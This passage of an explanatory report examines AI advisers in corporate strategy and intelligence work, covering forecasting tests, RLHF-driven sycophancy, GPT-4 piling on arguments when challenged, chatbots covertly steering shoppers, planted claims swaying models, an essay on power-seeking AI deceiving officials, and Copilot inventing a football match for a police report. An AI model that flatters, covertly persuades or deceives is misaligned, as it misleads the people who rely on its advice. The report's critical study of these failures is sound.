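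The people who entered may not have been the world's best forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent tournament successes as closer to "exhibition results" than to wins in stringent contests.

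Even with these doubts, deferring to AI makes sense for some business questions. A manager with no record in forecasting who needs to know whether a regulator will approve a product by March should probably adopt the estimate of a well-tested AI system, unless they have relevant information that the system lacks. Businesses' own forecasts are often poor. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years and found that firms predicted even their own sales badly and with too much precision.

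AI forecasts are also cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI forecasting company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Mantic, another AI forecasting start-up, already supplies a large American company with likely regulatory scenarios and has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

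These are specialised systems that search for evidence and often combine several models. General chatbots are about six months behind them, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The tournament results may therefore not apply to the answer an executive gets from ChatGPT.

### Why strategy offers so little feedback

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Checking this takes many results. Suppose an AI gives a 70 per cent chance to each of 200 unrelated events. If it is calibrated, about 140 should happen, and the total will fall between about 127 and 153 in 95 per cent of such tests. If each event really had only a 50 per cent chance, the total would almost never reach 127, so we could detect the error.

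Suppose the AI gives each of ten acquisitions a 70 per cent chance of success. If it is right about the odds, there is still a 15 per cent chance that five or fewer will succeed. If the true chance is 50 per cent, seven or more will succeed about 17 per cent of the time. Ten results therefore cannot reliably distinguish a good adviser from a bad one, and a board that makes two large acquisitions a decade would need 50 years to collect them.

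The board could test the AI on other companies' past mergers, but the model's training data may include how those turned out. Testing it on mergers announced after its training would avoid that problem, but the board would have to wait years for the results and would probably be using a different model by then. Directors would also need to agree on what counts as success, since a merger can raise sales and lower profits.

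A company deciding whether to enter the Brazilian market needs to forecast its profits both if it enters and if it stays out, but it can only check the forecast for the option it chooses. Such *conditional* forecasts may be harder for AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year before the post and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts the blogger consulted expected AI to get better at them gradually, but thought it was still behind the best human forecasters.

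Accurate conditional forecasts can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose companies tend to enter Brazil when its economy is booming. An AI might correctly predict that companies that enter will earn high profits overall, even if the boom causes those profits and entry adds nothing to them. To decide whether to enter, a board needs to know how much entry itself would change the company's profits.

Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, then check an AI's causal forecasts against the results. The real world is harder to predict than the game, so a good score would be only suggestive evidence that the AI can forecast the effects of real decisions.

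Csaszar and colleagues point out another difference between their test and many strategic decisions. A Kickstarter project's funding depends on how the public responds, while a merger's success also depends on how well managers combine the two companies and whether rivals react, for example by cutting prices. An AI that predicts public demand well may be poor at predicting these other factors.

Boards can get some feedback sooner by asking narrower questions, such as whether regulators will approve a merger by June or how many of the other company's engineers will leave within a year. If the AI answers enough of these well, the board has reason to rely on it for similar questions, but still has little evidence about whether the AI can judge what the merger is worth.

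## How can an AI adviser mislead someone who is paying attention?

A careful user of an AI adviser might check its facts, question its reasoning and compare its answer with a second model's, but each of these precautions can fail. The facts may be true but selected to support what the user already thinks, the adviser may respond to a challenge with more arguments for the same conclusion, and the second model may make the same mistake. The adviser may also serve the aims of a seller or an adversary without the user knowing. Researchers have observed some of these problems in people taking advice, but have inferred others from tests on models alone.

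### Agreement that training rewards

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, comes partly from how developers train models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers typically ask people which of two answers they prefer. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

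If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to give agreement a high score. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Sharma and other researchers analysed a set of ratings from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of it, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to:

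probability before training × e^(β × reward)

β measures how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. Suppose a user believes something false, and before training the model agrees with the user in 30 per cent of its answers and corrects them in the rest. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, agreement rises to 54 per cent when β is 1 and 76 per cent when β is 2. If it scores correction one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14 per cent when β is 1.

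The effect is much smaller when the model is already confident. A model that would otherwise agree with the false belief 1 per cent of the time would agree less than 3 per cent of the time when β is 1. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions the model could plausibly answer either way, which include many strategic questions.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in personal advice. They gave 11 models general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful actions, and 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases.

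The study's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This is probably an average of gaps in percentage points rather than a ratio, because the reported gaps for the three sets of questions were 48, 51 and 47, and a ratio is impossible to calculate for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. If the gaps are in percentage points, models endorsed the user's action in about 87 per cent of the general advice answers that gave a clear verdict, compared with 39 per cent for humans. But the typical model gave a clear verdict on fewer than a third of those questions, and the measure excludes the rest.

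Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. In a separate experiment with imaginary conflicts, thinking the advice came from a human rather than an AI made no significant difference.

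In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. This may explain how an attentive reader can miss sycophancy, by checking every fact in an answer without noticing what it leaves out. For example, a chief executive who favours a price cut might read an accurate account of its benefits that omits how a rival would respond. The research covered personal conflicts, so applying it to business plans is an inference. Models also do not always say what the user hopes to hear. ChatGPT's first answer to Krafton's chief executive was unwelcome but sound.

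Developers can argue that they know how to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Many of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are old, so newer ones may be less sycophantic. However, users rated the sycophantic answers higher, so a developer that removes the flattery risks making its product less popular.

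Users can protect themselves by hiding their opinion, since a model can't agree with a view it has no sign of. This is harder than it sounds because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, the framing of a question or earlier messages in the conversation can imply a view.

### More arguments when challenged

Challenging an AI's recommendation is useful only if the AI defends right recommendations more often than wrong ones. Suppose 70 per cent of its recommendations are right and, when challenged, it defends 90 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. A recommendation it defends then has a 78 per cent chance of being right. If it defends both equally often, the chance stays at 70 per cent, however good its arguments sound.

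Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes research by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues on 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, GPT-4 also produced large amounts of analysis that nobody had asked for.

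This behaviour can coexist with sycophancy, even though a sycophantic model might be expected to give way when a user objects. GPT-4 could flatter the consultants while defending the same brand, for example by telling them "You are correct in your assessment". *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites several studies in which models did change their position under pressure. Both giving way and standing firm are misleading if they happen regardless of which side is right.

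The consultants study is better evidence about GPT-4's tactics than about their effect. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds or chose the wrong brand because of these tactics. In an earlier experiment, BCG Henderson Institute found that people who used GPT-4 for business problem solving performed 23 per cent worse than those without it, and that even people warned about wrong answers did not challenge them. GPT-4 misled those participants without any escalation, so persuasion under questioning may add little to the harm. Both studies also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

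A defender of the model could add that good human advisers also stand by their recommendations and offer more evidence when someone doubts them. To show that GPT-4 behaved worse, researchers would need to compare how it responded to mistaken objections with how it responded to sound ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that AI can change people's minds. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere asked people to discuss a British policy question by text with either a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with the policy out of 100 before and after the discussion.

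The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Those debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In another experiment, the AI raised charity donations by 21 pence out of each £1 bonus compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

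The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a person would have had at most about 23 seconds to check each of the 37 claims.

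Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. These are correlations, and the limited AI was both slower and briefer, so the experiment cannot show that the number of claims alone made the difference.

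These results are a poor guide to how much an ordinary adviser persuades, because the researchers had instructed the AI to change people's minds. They also compared the AI with human strangers, and an executive may find a trusted colleague more convincing. The AI's lead over humans was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

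The AI's effect on people also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Delaying a decision should therefore weaken the effect of a persuasive but mistaken argument, as long as nobody repeats it, but a board that votes on the afternoon of the conversation would do so before the effect had time to fade.

### Leanings that a single answer hides

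An AI adviser may favour certain recommendations whatever the user's circumstances. Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona asked language models for guidance on workplace problems (Fortune, 2026). The models tended to recommend whatever was closest to current buzzwords, even when it wasn't the best fit for the scenario. The researchers, who described their work in Harvard Business Review, call this "trendslop".

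According to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*, researchers asked GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models for strategic advice tens of thousands of times. The models gave nearly identical recommendations regardless of the industry or how much detail the question included.

A company learns very little about itself from advice that an AI gives to every company, even if the advice is right. Suppose 60 companies out of 100 should invest in new products and 40 should cut costs. An AI that tells all of them to invest will be right 60 per cent of the time. The 40 companies that should cut costs would each receive a fluent argument for investing, and their directors could study it closely without discovering that the other 99 companies had received the same advice.

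Models may pick up some biases by imitating human behaviour in their training text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and Qwen for social proof bias, the tendency to favour an option because other people chose it. The models showed the bias even though the human behaviour described to them clearly revealed nothing about what people preferred. This would be the case if, for example, every customer bought the same brand because the shop had run out of the others. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that models may even learn to reproduce a human bias from scientific papers about it.

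Giving a model the right method does not always remove its biases. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B for five known human biases, using a standard business problem in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. For example, if a newspaper costs 40 pence, sells for £1 and is worthless the next day, each missed sale loses 60 pence of profit and each unsold copy wastes 40 pence. The seller should therefore order enough to meet demand on 60 per cent of days. The biases persisted even when the models had the formula for the best order.

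The study attributes this to the models' architecture, but the evidence shows only that knowing the formula was not enough. The models are old, and a current system could run the calculation as a program. Few strategic decisions have a formula, though, so bias in strategic advice would be harder to find and correct.

Intelligence analysts have reason to worry that an AI adviser may favour some countries over others. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how models treated politicians, countries and companies, and found stronger biases in larger models. Russian entities scored lower when the question was in Russian than when it was in English. The difference was small (d = 0.167, about a sixth of a standard deviation) and would rarely matter in one assessment, but it could matter more to an agency that used the same model for thousands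 of them.

Officials might also ask a model to simulate how a rival government would react in a crisis. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played games in English and Vietnamese in which they could cooperate or act selfishly. GPT-4o's behaviour varied most between the languages and Mistral Large's varied least. These games are far simpler than a real crisis, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would recommend escalation. But they suggest that changing the model or the language could change the result of the same simulation.

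Human advisers follow fashions too, and the Esade researchers compare AI to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". A client who knows an adviser's habits can allow for them, whether the adviser is a consultant or a model. But a model's leanings only become visible when someone compares its answers across many cases, and an executive who asks about one company sees only one answer.

### When a second model makes the same mistake

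An executive who suspects that one model is wrong might ask another. This helps less if the two models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose each gives the wrong answer to 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions. Both will be wrong on 4 per cent of questions (20 per cent of 20 per cent) if their errors are independent, but on 20 per cent if they always make the same mistakes.

Most real pairs of advisers probably fall in between. If *c* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, both will be wrong in 4 + 16*c* per cent of cases. The table shows the results for every 100 questions.

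| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | First model's 20 errors that the second exposes by disagreeing | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If the models' errors are independent, agreement between them cuts the chance of a mistake from 20 per cent to about 6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls only to 14 per cent. In both cases the executive sees two models giving the same answer, and cannot tell from one question how much confidence their agreement justifies.

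Two AI models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because developers train models on much of the same text and reward them in similar ways. The user also tends to give both models the same question and documents, so a slanted question may push both towards the same wrong answer.

Models from different developers share some weaknesses. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested how well models recommended products when given irrelevant or misleading cues. Claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered every model's accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 per cent. The near-identical strategic advice in the Esade research also suggests shared weaknesses. However, neither result measures how often two models are wrong about the same strategic decision, so readers can't use them to choose a row of the table.

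Human colleagues make correlated mistakes too, especially if they have read the same briefing or want to please the same boss, so a second model may be no worse than a second colleague. It is also cheap, and even with a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, it would expose 8 of the first model's 20 errors. But agreement between the models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

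Advice that would be sound for any one company can fail when its rivals follow it too. If a model correctly predicts that a new route would be profitable for one airline, but five rivals get the same advice and also open the route, all six may lose money on it.

### Advice that serves someone else's aims

An AI company or a retailer might want its chatbot to recommend particular products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well this would work. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

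| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book (per cent) | Accuracy in identifying promoted books (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
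| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Moving sponsored books up the list had little effect, but the chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. The warning and labels did not change that share by a statistically significant amount. The chatbot was less persuasive when its intent was hidden, but it still steered many more people than the search page did. Very few of them could say which books it had promoted.

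The participants were not clearly worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books should have been as good as the others on average. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

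A company choosing accounting software could lose far more than someone picking a free book, since the supplier that pays for promotion may not have the best product. It would also have more reason to compare alternatives. The experiment shows how effective a seller's instructions can be, but not how often commercial AI advisers have them.

Outsiders can influence an AI adviser's recommendations without controlling the model, by changing what it reads. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) asked three models to choose between a well-known brand and an invented one with identical specifications. Adding claims of clinical trials or customer testimonials to the invented brand's description overcame the known brand's advantage between 50 and 73 per cent of the time. Obvious sales pressure, such as warnings of scarcity, worked no more than 13 per cent of the time.

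The models accepted the seller's claim of a clinical trial without verifying it. A trial is a good reason to prefer a product if it took place, so the models' conclusion followed from the claims, and checking their reasoning would not have exposed the problem. The user would have needed to check whether the trial existed.

The same method could work against intelligence agencies. If an adversary planted false reports among the two hundred an analyst gives a model, the model might summarise them all faithfully and still reach the conclusion the adversary wanted. This is an inference from tests on shopping. Planted reports also fooled human analysts long before AI, so the open question is whether models are easier to fool.

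Human advisers may also change their advice because they expect the client to ask an AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what the AI will recommend but does not know whether the client will consult it. Suppose a consultant believes a company should order 100 machines. The manager's own first estimate is also 100, but the consultant knows the AI will suggest 130. The manager has a 50 per cent chance of consulting the AI and gives equal weight to every opinion they have.

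If the consultant recommends 100 machines, a manager who also consults the AI will average 100, 100 and 130 and order 110. In the model, the consultant can best offset this by recommending about 91. The manager will then order about 107 after consulting the AI, or about 95 without it. Both orders are wrong, even though the consultant and the manager each began with the right number. A consultant with a private reason to prefer a different order could steer the manager towards it in the same way.

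Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simpler version of this adjustment in a forecasting game with 69 people, and it made their final forecasts more accurate on average. The researchers set the adjustment themselves, so the game does not show that human advisers behave this way. But if AI advice is as uniform as the Esade research suggests, human advisers could easily predict it.

The most worrying possibility is that a model misleads users to pursue its own aims or those of someone who has tampered with it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that tells a government official that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. A foreign state might have corrupted the model's training, or the AI might be seeking power for itself. The essay offers arguments but no measurements.

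Experiments support part of that argument. The chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop could steer people covertly, and the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' debates could change minds partly with false claims. These results are evidence that a deceptive adviser could succeed. But the researchers had told the models in both experiments to persuade, so we can learn little from them about how likely a model is to deceive its users unprompted.

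An official could check a model's accusation against a colleague by asking other people. A model that slightly favoured one option in every briefing would be much harder to catch, because each briefing could look reasonable on its own.

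## How are intelligence analysts using AI?

Intelligence analysts use AI to search and translate material, choose what to read first and draft reports. The CIA says AI has generated a whole intelligence report, but the agency has not published the report or said how accurate it was. Most of the public evidence on how AI affects analysts' judgement comes from speeches, interviews and arguments by people in the profession. In the best-documented failure, a British police force included a fictitious football match generated by Microsoft's Copilot in an official assessment.

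### From raw reports to a judgement

The analyst in the earlier example has two hundred reports of troop movements near a border. They might include intercepted messages, satellite photographs and accounts from human sources, some of whom may be lying. The analyst decides how far to believe each report, looks for an explanation that fits them and writes a judgement for a minister or a general.

In Britain, the judgement has two parts. One is a term from the Probability Yardstick, a standard scale on which "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75 per cent. The other is a statement of how confident the analyst is in the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can call an invasion likely but have low confidence in that judgement, for example because it depends on a single source.

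Martin's *AI and expertise* describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A minister who acts on an assessment is therefore relying on an adviser. If the analyst relied on AI, the minister also depends on a system they did not choose and may not know about.

The table shows where the analyst could use AI in the border example, and a mistake at each stage that they might not notice.

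| Stage | What the analyst asks AI to do | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Find earlier reports on the same army units | Misses reports that use a unit's old name |
| Translation | Translate intercepted messages | Turns a joke into a threat |
| Triage | Pick out the reports most worth reading | Leaves out the one that doesn't fit |
| Hypotheses | Suggest explanations for the movements | Omits the right explanation |
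| Drafting | Write a first version of the judgement | Drops a doubt about a source |

Triage is among the most attractive uses, because analysts lack the time to read everything. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a week, of which 20 matter, and its staff can read 500. If they chose at random, they would find one of the 20 on average. Analysts choose better than that, but an AI system that showed them 18 of the 20 would still be very valuable.

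However, the two it missed might be the most important. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* that a system tuned to familiar patterns may keep looking in the same places. A system that learned from past crises would be most likely to discard the signs of a new kind of crisis, so the analyst would never see them.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that refusing to use AI carries risks. British standards require analysts to cover the available information comprehensively, and an agency that ignores a useful tool may fail to do so. They cite a 2019 Deloitte estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. That estimate predates modern chatbots, and analysts who check the output by hand will lose some of the time they save.

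### The CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software to flag trends, draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with its tradecraft standards, the agency's rules for sound analysis. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

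The number of projects is a poor measure of how much analysts rely on AI. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describes them as tests, in areas such as data processing and translation, and some may never have reached analysts. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, McMahon (2024) describes an earlier internal tool, similar to ChatGPT, that the CIA launched to help analysts use publicly available information.

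Journalists disagree about how independently AI produced the report. Defense One writes only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Semafor goes further in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", and OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* calls it "autonomous".

All these descriptions could fit a report that AI wrote in full after an officer had chosen the question and the documents, or one that nobody touched or checked. The CIA has not said publicly what the report was about or whether its conclusions were right. It might have been a routine summary of foreign news or an assessment of a government's intentions, and only an assessment of that kind would show that the CIA trusts AI with difficult judgements.

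Government Executive (2026) reports that people would remain involved when the coworkers are used, and Ellis said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But an analyst who receives a draft of the key judgments, which are an assessment's main conclusions, starts from the AI's answer and may never form an independent one. The same is true of an executive whose briefing already contains the AI's conclusion. Using AI to check an analyst's finished draft against the standards is less risky, because the analyst has already done the reasoning. If the same model both writes and checks the draft, though, it may miss its own mistakes.

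The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, says the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to AI because "It doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, makes a similar case in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warning that American intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. Delay does carry risks, but the case for moving quickly is stronger for translation, where a second linguist can check a sample, than for key judgments, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

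Ellis also said the CIA would use several AI suppliers so that no single company could restrict its work. Defense One notes that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after the company refused to relax its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the CIA switches models, though, what analysts have learned about the old model's mistakes may not apply to the new one.

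### How AI can frame the question

In the June 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, an associate professor at the National Intelligence University argued that AI influences analysis before anyone reaches a conclusion. Earlier technologies, such as new sensors, mostly gave analysts more material, and people still came up with explanations and argued over them. Generative AI suggests explanations itself and can do so each time the analyst asks another question, so the analyst may gradually move from forming ideas to judging the AI's.

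Suppose the analyst in the border example asks an AI for possible explanations and receives three: an exercise, an invasion, or a bluff to win concessions. The analyst weighs the evidence carefully and chooses the bluff. But the army is actually preparing to put down a revolt in its own border province. Weighing the evidence carefully could not have corrected the mistake, because the right explanation was not on the list. Experiments that count how often people accept a wrong answer would not measure how an AI influences people by omitting an explanation.

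The professor expects two longer-term effects. AI may steer analysts towards the most common interpretation, so that fewer of them dissent. It may also reduce the discussions with mentors that teach junior analysts how to think through a problem. If so, junior staff could produce good drafts for years without developing the judgement to review other people's.

*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), advised the US Air Force to plan for a possible loss of skill among analysts, for example by building datasets for them to practise on. It also recommended that analysts learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors, and that the Air Force choose tools selectively because staff tire of new ones. The study focused on finding and tracking targets. Analysts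 who judge a government's intentions usually wait longer to learn whether they were right, so a decline in their skills could be harder to notice.

The professor made five recommendations to intelligence agencies:

- State which parts of an analysis came from AI, and describe the prompts.
- Enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and other structured techniques that keep human thinking central.
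- Use several AI models together with human judgement, so that analysts do not all converge on the same answer.
- Train analysts to recognise AI's limitations, such as invented facts, bias and overconfidence.
- Keep audit logs, and review cases in which judgements derived from AI led to mistakes.

Her article presents an argument without experimental evidence, and it doesn't measure dissent or how well junior analysts learn. She supports the argument partly by writing that a language model, if asked, will explain that it cannot generate new knowledge. This support is weak, because a model's description of itself mostly reflects its training and is poor evidence of what it can do. Her main argument doesn't depend on this point, because an incomplete list of explanations can mislead an analyst whether or not the system that wrote it can think.

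AI might also broaden an analyst's thinking. Some of the people Hughes and colleagues interviewed suggested using it to challenge assessments and offer other viewpoints. Human colleagues leave out explanations too, especially when they all share an assumption. To find out whether AI does more to broaden or narrow analysts' thinking, an agency could ask some analysts to list explanations before consulting it and others to do so afterwards, then compare the lists.

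### How to tell a minister that AI was involved

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned Hughes and colleagues to study how analysts should explain AI's limitations to decision-makers. The researchers work at or with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024, they held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election-security problem using made-up results from an AI classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

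The officials examined the AI's results much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. They were willing to start an investigation based on its results but wanted other evidence before taking high-stakes action. They may have been more careful than usual because they knew that AI had produced the results and that researchers were watching them.

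Such caution is possible only if decision-makers know that AI contributed. Most interviewees thought a final report usually needs to disclose only that AI contributed, because the analyst is responsible for judging the system's reliability. Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the report simple and making technical details available on request. An agency could do this and still follow the professor's first recommendation by keeping the prompts on file but leaving them out of the minister's copy.

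Hughes and colleagues propose giving analysts only two technical measures of a system's performance, its accuracy and its consistency over time. Analysts would combine these into one rating and use it when choosing the wording of the final judgement. Busy readers need something this simple, but a single rating can mislead.

Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of the fake accounts on a social network during an election and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. The table shows its results for 10,000 accounts.

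| Fake accounts among the 10,000 | Fakes flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82 |

The classifier is equally good in both cases, but the chance that a flagged account is fake is very different. An analyst who passes on a rating without estimating how common fake accounts are could lead a minister to accuse hundreds of genuine users. A classifier's performance can also decline after testing. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases.

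The proposal suits classifiers better than chatbots. Researchers can count how many fake accounts a classifier misses, but nobody has an equivalent error rate for a language model's prediction of whether a particular government will invade. The analyst would have to describe that uncertainty in words, and Hughes and colleagues recommend that the government agree on standard terms for this. They also recommend formal accreditation for AI systems, basic training for decision-makers and optional expert briefings before important meetings.

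Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes more familiar. That would be justified if the officials had also seen evidence that the systems were accurate, but familiarity alone is not such evidence.

### The football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police had to assess the risks of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force first planned for visiting supporters to attend, but changed its position after looking into the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 16 October, the city council's safety advisory group followed the force's recommendation and advised that Maccabi supporters should receive no tickets.

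After public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider the question on 24 October and asked the police for a written report. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. But *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that an interviewee told the police inspectorate that Microsoft Copilot had invented the match. Guildford then wrote to MPs to confirm this and apologise.

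The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that Guildford did not intentionally mislead MPs, because nobody had told him about the use of Copilot before he gave evidence. It also cites evidence that this use was unauthorised. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that the home secretary declared she had no confidence in him, the first such declaration in two decades. The police complaints watchdog began investigating officers' conduct.

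The advisory group received the report containing the invented match eight days after it decided to exclude the supporters, so the match cannot explain that decision. But the committee, drawing on confidential evidence, found that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. Some of this material was in a letter the police sent to the group on 10 October, before the decision. The committee does not list every claim that came from AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much Copilot influenced the decision.

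Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, including these four. He attributed only the first to AI.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
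| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The second error may have been human. The Dutch commanders recalled telling the force that 5,000 officers had been on duty for a different match, in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption".

The force's wider failings would have been serious even without AI. In his preliminary findings, Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced its assessment of the supporters. The force consulted the Dutch police but apparently not police elsewhere who had dealt with Maccabi supporters more recently. An officer threw away his handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police. Some material in the report bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the force recommended the ban before it consulted the local Jewish community.

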